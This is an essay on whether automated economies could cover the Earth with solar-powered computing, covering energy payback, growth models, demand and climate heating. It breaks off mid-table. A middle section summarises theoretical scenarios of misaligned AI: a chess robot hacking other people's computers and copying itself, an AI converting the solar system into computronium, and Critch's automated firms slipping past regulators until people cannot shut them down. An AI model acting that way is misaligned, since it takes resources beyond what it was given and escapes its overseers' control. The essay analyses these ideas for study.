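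### Why energy payback time limits growth

An economy that runs on solar power has to spend energy making panels before they produce any. The energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy needed to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if its entire output goes into making more panels, the stock can grow by at most a tenth each day. In general,

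g ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time. The stock therefore needs at least 0.69 × T to double, or about seven days in this example. It doesn't help if robots and land cost nothing.

The fourth part of Binder's series calculates this limit for the 2017 economy, assuming that robots replace workers, plants run at the emergency pace and there are no offices or other facilities for people. With present energy sources, the whole economy can grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If it switches to electricity from solar farms, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year, and doubling takes about 17 months. Solar farms in this model take 1.57 years to generate the energy used to build them, so the power sector alone couldn't grow faster than 0.64 a year.

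Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but an economy doubling every seven months would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before coal ran out. Making energy free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### A panel that lasts one year

Today's solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them partly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, most panels are new at any given time, and the material in one durable panel would be better used to make several flimsy ones, so the roll-out plastic film needs to last only a year.

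A square metre of the film, with its staples, takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 28 hours. A working system with batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line takes about 10 days to do the same, of which the panels account for 1.8 days, the batteries for 2, and the cables, converters and power line for 6.6. Even if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the system would still need more than 3 days.

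The 10 days leave out the energy needed to build the factories. In a slow economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads its own energy cost over decades of output. In a fast-growing one, most smelters are only weeks old and have made little metal so far. An aluminium smelting pot has to run for about 16 days before as much energy has gone into the metal as went into building the pot, and a field robot that installs equipment has to work for 242. Adding up all these processes gives a payback time that gets longer as growth gets faster:

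T = 10.4 + 154g

with T in days and g per day. At the limit, g equals 1/T, so

154g² + 10.4g = 1

which gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling in 13 days.

Some of the inputs are guesses. The most optimistic is that delivery trucks would need to work for only 38 days to match the energy that went into making them, compared with 732 days for American trucking today. Using 732 days raises the doubling time from 13 days to about 16, so the result doesn't depend much on that guess.

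Delays lengthen the doubling time further. Metals take days to refine, solar panels that robots finish at sunset generate no power until morning, and a smelter can't produce metal until it is built. With these delays, the doubling time for this version is 16 days. It ranges from about ten days to a month across four versions with different storage and power lines, and with up to twelve days of extra delay at each step of the supply chain.

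These limits apply only to the energy sector, and they depend on technology that nobody has deployed at scale. Solar cells with two perovskite layers are still mostly a laboratory product. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but it has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used AI models to help design the system and estimate the size of its factories, and no one has built one. He doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much below the energy limit, but says that robots, vehicles and chips might, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from first principles.

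### How long 17 doublings would take

The table shows how long the increase from 55 GW to 6 PW would take at these growth rates. For any other continuous growth rate, the time in years is 11.6 (the natural logarithm of the 109,000-fold increase) divided by that rate.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to reach 6 PW | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA projection for 2025 to 2030 | About 5 years | 80 to 86 years | Today's economy keeps up this growth long after 2030 |
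| Automated economy on solar power, 0.48 a year | 17 months | 24 years | Full automation, 2017 methods, everything reinvested |
| Automated economy on present energy sources, 1.15 a year | 7 months | 10 years | The same, with fossil fuels that could not actually supply 6 PW |
| Limit set by energy payback | 10 days to a month | 5.5 to 17 months | Untested technology, and nothing but energy limits growth |

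The 24 years start when automation is complete and the economy has already shifted towards making machines, so the slow start before then would add a few years. People would also want to consume some of the output. If they consumed half, growth would be roughly half as fast and take about 48 years. Handmer's estimate of about 20 years is close to the 24-year figure.

Data centres could complete the first six doublings without any new power plants if they took over all the electricity the world now generates, about 3.3 TW on average. The remaining 11 doublings would need new supply and would take about 16 years at a continuous growth rate of 0.48 a year. The number of doublings to count therefore depends on whether the question is about computing or energy, and on how much of other users' electricity the data centres could buy.

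The last row is not a realistic forecast. With a doubling time of 16 days, machines would have to put panels on half the world's land in the final 16 days, covering more than the area of the European Union every day. At a growth rate of 0.48 a year, they would cover about the area of the EU every month, which is also hard to picture but doesn't run into any known physical limit.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth much more slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. For example, a builder who gets perfect plans for free still has to wait for the electrician. The remaining human tasks are the "weak links" in the paper's subtitle, and they limit total output.

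How tightly they hold output back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At that value, if cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from much smaller changes.

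The full model lets automation spread over time and also speed up research. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point. If people always have to do some of the essential tasks, growth does not explode in either version. It eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, around 0.5% a year.

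These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Binder replies that a few tasks that are hard to automate matter less than they seem to, because workers who lose their other tasks can move to those. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 3.6-fold for the same case, because it assumes workers stay where they are. Their full model does let workers move, so the disagreement over this example is smaller than it looks. But Binder's 20-fold figure assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining jobs well,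 for example that accountants can become good electricians. Even if they can, 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. An economy growing to 6 PW would have to automate the last tasks too, or find a way to do without them. Binder expects it to have solved this problem by then.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) suspects that the model leaves out much of what is new about AI. He points out that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as investment allowed, and no way for AI to improve itself separately from other technology. He admits it's much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them.

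The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the disagreement almost entirely to timing. It argues that σ stops mattering once no human tasks are left, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones would presumably accept the first claim, since *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. So both sides think that growth could explode if machines took over every essential task. They disagree about whether that will happen around 2030, in the second half of the century or never.

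They also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast the money value of output, while Binder counts physical goods, which may multiply quickly while their prices collapse. Data centres' electricity use has grown by 17% while the economy has grown by only 2% or 3% a year, and solar panels could likewise spread over a great deal of land without faster economic growth.

### What robots can do in 2026

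Jones and Tonetti give mostly physical examples of work that people will probably still do for decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten classroom. Binder answers that an industrial explosion needs machines that can dig, weld, assemble and repair, not care workers or teachers. Of the three examples, rewiring is the closest to the work those machines would do.

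Robots have improved because their developers now use the methods that worked for language and images. In August 2026 Binder described systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learned from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Language models can also direct robot arms and fly drones. Prices have fallen too. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to price its full-sized Optimus at $20,000.

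He argues that hardware isn't holding robots back. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A skilled enough controller can apparently do a lot with a crude hand. An AI system that could do every remote job would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control, so he expects it could run a robot.

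*Weak links and limits to economic growth* also predicts capable robots, but for the opposite reason. According to the paper, the software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing, and the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. It predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade. Because the two sources disagree about which half of the problem is solved, it's reasonable to suspect that neither half is fully solved. A factory owner would first want to know how many hours these robots can work before a person has to step in, and neither source gives a figure.

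There are also very few robots of this kind. According to Forethought, companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2025. Binder's model requires about 20 million within four years of full automation. Epoch AI judged that factories could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged, so 20 million seems feasible. But manufacturers have little reason to build on that scale until the robots can do enough useful work to justify their cost.

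### Whether chips would hold everything up

Another objection, from a reader's comment on the first part of Binder's series, is that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year might be harder than doubling anything else. The chip industry is extremely complex and has long lead times. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The reader suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after about four doublings, even if they weren't at first.

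Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital in his fast-growing economy, and that the economy could compensate for slow construction by starting more factories earlier. He conceded that growth could slow a lot if replacing a worker took a thousand times more computing than he assumes. Another reader thought manufacturers could quickly expand production of older, coarser chips, which don't need the most advanced lithography.

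Binder's reply is fairly persuasive for the economy he models, though averages over a few hundred sectors can't show a shortage of one machine from one supplier. The reply is weaker for a planet covered in data centres, because computing is a small part of his economy, which is mostly devoted to machinery, metals and energy. If computing used most of the 6 PW, chips would be one of the economy's main products.

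Today a server with eight processors costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. The server itself accounts for almost two-thirds of that. At that price, the 500 billion servers that 6 PW could run would cost about $200 quadrillion, or nearly 2,000 years of the world's present output. Prices would fall a long way over 17 doublings, and an automated economy would be much larger than today's. But panels made of plastic film would probably get cheap much sooner than processors, so the economy could cover a lot of desert before it had enough chips to use the electricity.

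## Would anyone want that much computing?

Even a fully automated economy would keep doubling only if someone had a use for what it made, whether a customer, a government or an AI system with its own aims. People were debating whether growth has to use ever more of the planet long before AI was part of the discussion, and that older debate gives little support to the idea that computing would cover the Earth.

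### Whether growth needs more energy

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of how population, farming, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. The physicist Tom Murphy describes the results in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). Under most assumptions the model society collapsed before 2100, often around the middle of the century. It collapsed even with doubled resources, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls combined. It avoided collapse only when the team capped industrial output and made births equal deaths from 1975. The society collapsed because pollution and depletion took decades to restrain consumption, and by then it was too late.

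Economists attacked the study, and many people now believe that events have proved it wrong. Murphy thinks it's too early to say, since most of the modelled collapses are still in the future. But the model tracked physical quantities and left out money, so it couldn't show that the economy must stop growing when its use of materials and energy does.

Murphy's own argument starts with arithmetic. World energy use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century, and he picks 2.3% because it gives a factor of ten every hundred years. From 18 TW today, that leads to about 100 TW in 2100, 1,000 TW in 2200 and more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years. After 1,300 years it exceeds the entire output of the Sun. Humanity would pass 6 PW, the most that panels on all land could supply, in about 250 years. (Murphy got a similar ceiling of 7,000 TW for solar power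 on land in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog.)

He doesn't expect this to happen. He presents the extrapolation as absurd to show that growth must stop first, and he thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades as fossil fuels run down.

Economists usually reply that growth means more value, which needn't take more energy. Noah Smith, who moved from physics to economics, made this argument in 2012 and later reposted it on his blog, Noahpinion. He accepts that energy use can't grow forever, but points out that economists use "long-term growth" to mean a trend lasting more than a decade or two. He adds that people could go on inventing better things, including virtual worlds, without using more power.

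Worldwide, the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year, according to Murphy, but output has grown by about 3% a year, so energy use has still risen by about 2%. Economists call this relative decoupling. Several rich countries have achieved absolute decoupling, in which energy use stays flat or falls while output grows. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its economy had grown by about 60%. Britain's energy use fell by more than a quarter over the same period while its output rose by more than a third.

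Some of this is an accounting effect. When a rich country imports steel that it used to make, the energy used to make it appears in another country's statistics. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. Jonathan Boston, in *Living Within Biophysical Limits*, reviews the dispute between "green growth" and "degrowth" supporters and finds it still uncertain how much economic activity the planet can sustain.

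Murphy also argues that decoupling can't go on forever. If physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the economy still grows tenfold each century, they would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would be almost free, so one person could buy them all up and raise the price. Smith answers that air is essential, limited and free, and nobody has taken control of the supply.

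Air is a weak comparison because there is far more of it than anyone needs, while Murphy imagines an energy supply that has reached a hard limit. Farming is a better comparison. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy considered an economy barely workable if food production had shrunk to 1% of output, since farmers would be too poor to share in everyone else's gains. American farms already produce only about 1% of the country's output. He may be right that the share has a minimum, but that minimum is evidently low.

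Murphy thinks energy growth will stop because of physical limits, and Smith thinks the economy can do without it. Neither gives a reason to expect energy use to climb steadily to 6 PW, so their disagreement hardly matters to the question of covering the Earth. Anyone who expects that climb has to identify a new source of demand, and computing is the obvious candidate.

### Cheaper computing and total energy use

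Most uses of energy have a natural limit. A house needs only so much heat. Do the Math notes that refrigerators in 2011 used half as much energy as those of 35 years earlier, but households didn't buy twice as many. Some people keep a second one, but very few would want ten.

Economists call it a rebound effect when people use more of something because it has become more efficient. If the extra use exceeds the saving, so that total energy use rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

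Which of these happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Let e be the energy needed for one computing task, and suppose the price of the task falls in proportion to e. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, so that cutting the price by 1% raises the number of tasks by about ε%. Total energy use then varies as

E ∝ e^(1 − ε)

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. A tenfold fall in the energy per task would cut total use by 37% if ε is 0.8, and raise it by 58% if ε is 1.2.

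So far, the IEA's figures for AI fit the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to higher total energy use. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built mainly for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, these data centres would have had to do at least 15 times as many tasks. If lower prices were the only cause of that increase, a price elasticity of demand of about 1.18 would explain it.

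But lower prices weren't the only cause. AI systems also gained abilities that nobody could buy a year earlier at any price, and companies built data centres ahead of the demand they expected. Shortages of chips and grid connections, meanwhile, held growth back. So 1.18 is only an illustration, and even a correct figure for 2025 might not hold after another thousandfold fall in price.

Efficiency can't improve forever either. The blog post *Canine mechanics and banking* extrapolates the trends of its time and estimates that computers will reach Landauer's limit around 2048. After that, twice as much computing would take twice as much energy, unless engineers had made reversible computers work.

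### Profit

Companies build data centres because customers pay for what the computers do. If AI systems could do any job, the potential market would be far larger. A server that costs $425,000 and matches 30 human brains costs about $14,000 per brain-equivalent. With that price spread over five years and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running one brain-equivalent continuously costs roughly $3,100 a year. If the software can do an accountant's job, this is far less than an accountant's salary, and it would still be worth paying if competition drove the value of the work down to a tenth of that salary.

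At planetary scale, running the 15 trillion brain-equivalents that 6 PW could power would cost about $47 quadrillion a year, some 400 times the world's present output. Someone would have to consider the computing worth that much. The cost would presumably fall a long way, and if it fell a thousandfold, a world economy a few times larger than today's could afford the $47 trillion a year. But the value of each additional brain-equivalent would fall too. The first million AI researchers working on a disease might cure it, leaving less for the next million to do.

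The profit motive doesn't require misaligned AI, only owners with a service to sell.

### Who would buy a car every other day?

A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series asked why consumption doesn't rule out very fast growth. Companies now make things because a person eventually wants them. The reader argued that if people stay in control, the economy should grow only as fast as people want more, and that nobody wants to buy a car every other day.

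Another participant answered with an analogy to *Factorio*, a video game in which the player builds ever larger automated factories on an alien planet. The factories can double just as fast whether or not the native creatures want the products. The first reader objected that this dropped the condition that people stay in control. The other participant replied that the people in control might want things other than consumer goods. They could enter military or economic arms races, which have no upper limit on cost, or try to remake the world to suit an ideology or a religion.

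The first reader accepted that all this was technically possible but thought the scenarios were very specific and not what people normally mean when they predict that the economy will double every month. That is a fair criticism of forecasts that assume the economy will double because it could. But arms races are not unusual, and governments already spend more than 2% of world output on their armed forces for reasons other than satisfying consumers.

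Very fast growth would also make rivalry more dangerous. Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years, and about 55 times as much after ten if the difference lasted. A government that would otherwise be content to leave its deserts empty might fill them with solar panels to avoid falling that far behind, even though both countries would prefer to live more comfortably and build less.

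Such a race doesn't require misaligned AI either. Obedient systems would make it worse in one respect, because rulers could count on them to carry out any military programme they ordered. How far a race would go is hard to judge. Most countries spend a small share of their income on defence in peacetime, and rivals would have to fear each other much more than those countries do before they covered the Earth with computing.

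### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Demand could come from AI systems themselves, as well as from rich people and frightened governments. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. One is to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

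His example, on his site Self-Aware Systems, is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If the robot learns about the internet, it may realise that running programs on other people's computers could improve its play. It then has a reason to break into those computers, even though nobody gave it the goal of taking them. It may also have a reason to copy itself so that the copies can play chess.

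Before writing the book in which he imagined a covered Earth, Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper starts from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Its instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly all final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such goal, because an AI system could use them to think faster and for longer, make backups or strengthen its defences. Even a system that cared only about one small region of space could use material from elsewhere to protect it.

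In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named one possible failure "infrastructure profusion": an AI system turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving some innocent-looking goal. The academic John Danaher describes the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask an AI to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns the solar system, including the people who asked, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as well as possible. This is the most direct route to a planet covered in data centres, because computing is what the system needs more of.

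Giving AI systems modest goals might not stop them from acquiring more and more equipment. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it is 99.99% sure, another test might raise that to 99.999%. The improvement is tiny, but if the system has nothing better to do and testing has no downside, it will keep testing and acquiring equipment for more tests.

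The words "costs it nothing" matter a great deal here. Suppose the system chooses its actions to maximise

P − cR

where P is its probability of having met the goal, R is the amount of resources it uses and c is how much it minds using them. If c is zero, any increase in P is worth any amount of material. If c is even slightly above zero, the system stops as soon as another unit of resources would raise P by less than c. P can never exceed 1, so a system like this has a limit on how much it will ever take.

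Programmers would still have to define R properly, which may be the harder part. They would need to count the resources used by any helper the system built, and any damage it did to things they had forgotten to list. Bostrom also considers telling the system to stop once it is, say, 95% sure of success, but he says it might reach that level in a way no person would have thought of.

Other kinds of goal would also limit expansion. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* mention risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, all of which make a huge investment in infrastructure less attractive. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible.

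The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this whole line of thought. In a passage reproduced in the reading-group notes, he says that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of domineering men onto machines, since being clever is different from wanting something. Bostrom could agree with nearly all of this. His argument requires only that the machine have a goal and be able to notice what would help achieve it, not that it lust for power. Pinker's point works better against the assumption that a clever machine would have an open-ended goal. Developers train today's language models on text and then on tasks, rather than writing a formula like the one above into them, and nobody knows how closely a much more capable system trained this way would resemble Bostrom's agent.

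Bostrom qualifies the thesis as well. A system without easy ways to acquire resources might not find expansion worthwhile, and one with equally powerful competitors might find that they had already taken everything. He admits that nobody fully understands how the possibility of such rivals would change a system's reasoning.

Resource acquisition is the only motive here that normally requires misaligned AI. The people who asked the system about the Riemann hypothesis wanted an answer, but they would have objected to its using up the planet to find one. The system would also need enough power to ignore their objection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written an essay on a separate, disputed question, which is whether such a system would leave people a little sunlight.

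### Companies that trade with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an intermediate case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). No single system takes over in his story, and nobody sets out to harm anyone.

In one scenario, software that helps managers run companies works so well that managers let it do most of their jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then begin trading mainly with each other, because they make deals faster than companies run by people. Robot factories join them. Within a few years this "production web" can run without buying anything from outside, and most of its human workers have retired on generous terms.

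At first people do very well, because the companies sell them a huge range of goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the companies, since the main test under American competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers plainly aren't. Regulators lose track of the companies once they stop using ordinary banks. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep producing, but less and less of what they make benefits anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

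Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks also automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their own rules or decline. The versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing toward more production, whichever company or government takes each step. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, so changing the whole group's mind may be easier than stopping one person from going. He therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down one AI system at a time might not be enough.

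The weak point in Critch's story is the step from efficient companies to companies that no longer serve anyone. A fully automated company can trade as fast as its competitors and still pay its profits to shareholders, who can spend them on clean water and farmland. If every company did that, the web of companies would be extremely productive and people would own it. Critch avoids this outcome by making the companies' true objectives large, opaque networks of parameters that were trained for productivity and turn out not to include human survival. His story therefore depends on misaligned AI, though of a milder kind than Bostrom's, since no system has to plan to seize power and each could look well behaved for years. Later writers have called losses of this kind gradual disempowerment.

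### When people have had enough

Smith doubts that economic growth will go on forever. He thinks economists' usual assumption that people always want more of something must eventually fail, because human wants come from physical processes in the brain, and people could learn to change their desires directly. Liking the world as it is would be easier than building an endless supply of virtual goods. Even without new technology, people may stop wanting more because they have enough.

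The table shows how much computing would be enough to cover the Earth with solar farms. In it, everyone alive gets the 11 kW that a person in a rich country uses now, plus power for some number of brain-equivalents working for them day and night, assuming solar farms like those Handmer describes, which produce 12 watts per square metre.

| Brain-equivalents for each person | Share of land, with today's servers (400 W each) | Share of land, with computers as efficient as the brain (20 W each) |
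|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 23% | 6% |
| 500 | 97% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 18 times all land | 97% |

With computers at Landauer's limit, each person would have to use about 70 million brain-equivalents of computing before the panels covered all land. Ten tireless assistants would be a luxury by present standards, and supplying them to everyone could be done on less land than Russia covers. It is unclear what a family would use 10,000 of them for.

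Still, people have been wrong before about how much they would want, and a brain-equivalent needn't be an assistant. Somebody might want to live in a detailed simulated world with thousands of inhabitants. People also compete for status, as a reader of Smith's post pointed out, and they can't all get the status they want, because one person can move up only if another moves down. If having the largest simulated estate became a mark of rank, owners could keep enlarging theirs without anyone becoming more content.

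The satiation objection also assumes the customers are human. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg argues that information processing expands to fill the available room, creating new demands as it grows, until it reaches the limits of physics and technology. He also thinks individuals would gain flexibility and efficiency by existing as software. If AI systems or software people could own property and spend money, their numbers might grow as fast as their hardware, and human appetites would not limit that growth.

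Landowners may prefer to use their land for something else. Handmer's developer could outbid most farmers, but people who owned shares in an economy hundreds of times larger than today's could pay a great deal to keep a forest or a coastline. Deserts, bare rock and dunes make up nearly a fifth of the world's land. With today's hardware, solar panels on that area could run about 75 brain-equivalents for every living person, with no loss of farmland or forest. A rich and peaceful country might well stop there, though stopping would be harder if a hostile neighbour kept building.

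## What would planetary-scale computing do to the climate and to life?

Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so if machines release extra heat, the planet warms until the outgoing radiation again matches the absorbed sunlight plus that extra heat.

The astrophysicists Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

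(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance, 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²). Dividing by four spreads the light that the Earth's disc intercepts over the whole sphere. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, so the Earth absorbs an average of 238 W/m². Q is the heat that technology adds. On the right, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant that fixes how strongly a warm surface radiates, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which keeps part of that radiation from escaping. The surface now averages about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Comparing the planet with and without the added heat removes τ and σ:

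T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Humanity uses 20 TW of power, which comes to 0.04 W/m² when spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases that people have added, which is nearly 70 times as much.

| Heat released | Per square metre of the Earth | Warming by the formula | Rough warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
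| 20 TW | 0.04 W/m² | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| Doubled carbon dioxide, for comparison | 4 W/m² | 1.2°C | 3°C |
| 6 PW | 12 W/m² | 3.5°C | 9°C |
| 20 PW | 39 W/m² | 11°C | Too large to estimate this way |

The formula leaves out most of the climate's complexity. For example, warm air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects about 3°C of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, two and a half times what the formula gives. The last column shows the warming if the planet responded to machine heat in the same way. The formula also omits changes in clouds and the decades or centuries that the deep ocean takes to warm.

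Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations from 2009 in which the United States and western Europe each released 1.2 W/m² of heat. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. They consider this good agreement, but it's a weak test because wind carries much of one region's heat to others.

### Added heat and captured sunlight

How much heat a power source adds to the Earth depends on where its energy would have gone if nobody had used it. The energy in uranium, deuterium and coal would have stayed in the fuel, so a power station that consumes them adds heat. Sunlight that a satellite collects and beams down would otherwise have missed the planet, so it adds heat too. A solar panel on the ground mostly absorbs sunlight that the ground would have turned into heat anyway. The electricity moves some of that heat to a data centre without increasing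 the total.

Popular accounts often overlook the fact that carbon-free energy sources differ in how much they heat the atmosphere, and some academic accounts do too. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) treats carbon-free energy as only a temporary remedy, on the grounds that any further growth in capacity will still heat the atmosphere. The claim about heating is true of nuclear power, but only partly true of solar panels on the ground.

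Nuclear plants release more heat than the electricity they deliver. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, and a fusion plant that boiled water to drive turbines would probably do little better. Supplying 6 PW of nuclear electricity would release about 18 PW of heat, or 35 W/m². By the formula alone, that would warm the planet by 10°C.

Ground solar warms the planet mainly because panels are darker than most land. Averaged over the continents, land reflects roughly a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it and panels about a tenth, a difference of 0.15. About 200 W/m² reaches a sunny site. Clouds and air stop some of the reflected light on its way back up, so perhaps 70% of it would have escaped, and land makes up 29% of the planet. Covering all land would then have the same effect as adding

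200 × 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 6 W/m²

That is about half the effect of beaming down 6 PW from space and a sixth of the effect of generating the same power in nuclear plants. It would still warm the planet by 1.8°C according to the formula, or by around 4.5°C with feedbacks. The average reflectivity of land is uncertain, so any estimate from 4 to 8 W/m² would be defensible.

Covering the oceans as well would add little direct heating, because open water is already about as dark as a panel. So 20 PW from panels on land and sea might cause only a sixth as much direct heating as 20 PW of fusion heat. But the panels would also stop much of the evaporation that feeds clouds and rain, and nobody can work out the effect of that from a simple energy balance.

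Balbi and Lingam treat sunlight differently. They take P as the power that the panels absorb and A_s as the panels' albedo, and find that the extra heating is

Q_s = P × (A − A_s) / (1 − A_s)

For perfectly black panels this is 0.3P, so solar power heats the planet at most 30% as much as nuclear power does. This estimate understates the heating from solar power because P counts all absorbed sunlight as useful, while the panels assumed here deliver only about a fifth of the incoming light as electricity. But the albedo of 0.3 is for the whole planet and comes mostly from clouds, which panels on the ground can't darken, so using it overstates the heating.

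How much ground solar warms the planet depends heavily on location. Bright desert sand reflects 35% to 40% of sunlight. Under clear skies, a square metre of panel there adds about 40 watts of heat by darkening the ground, as much as it delivers in electricity. On sunny sand, ground solar is therefore no better for the planet's heat balance than power beamed from space, though it's still much better than a nuclear plant. A forest is nearly as dark as the panels that might replace it, so the swap would change reflection little, but clearing the trees would release their carbon.

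Researchers have modeled this for the Sahara. In 2018 Yan Li and colleagues simulated wind and solar farms covering the desert and found that rainfall there more than doubled, partly because new vegetation darkened the ground further. In 2021 Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated solar farms alone. Covering a fifth of the Sahara warmed the desert by 1.5°C and the world by 0.16°C. Covering half warmed the world by 0.39°C and shifted tropical rain belts, drying parts of the Amazon. Half the Sahara is only about 3% of the world's land, but it is among the brightest land, so covering all the continents would cause far less than 33 times as much warming.

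Engineers could try to cancel the warming. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and sunshades in space. Cancelling 12 W/m² would mean blocking about 5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would also cut the output of solar panels by about 5%. Removing carbon dioxide wouldn't work at this scale, because the concentration would have to halve three times, to around 50 parts per million, and most plants would starve well before that.

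### How long energy use could keep growing

Balbi and Lingam ask how long any technological civilisation could last on a planet like the Earth. They count from about 1800, when humanity used some 6,000 TWh a year, and assume that energy use grows steadily. At 1% growth a year, the added heat makes the planet dangerously hot within roughly 1,000 years.

One study found that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, as the loss of some species led to the loss of others that depended on them. At 12°C of warming, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for people and most other mammals to shed their body heat. At a surface temperature of about 330 kelvin, some 42°C above today's, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space.

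The table shows how much added heat it would take to reach each threshold, according to the formula, and how long energy use would take to grow to that level from today's 20 TW. The last column uses the growth rate of 0.48 a year that Binder calculated for an automated economy running on solar power.

| Warming | Heat needed | At 1% a year | At 3% a year | At 0.48 a year |
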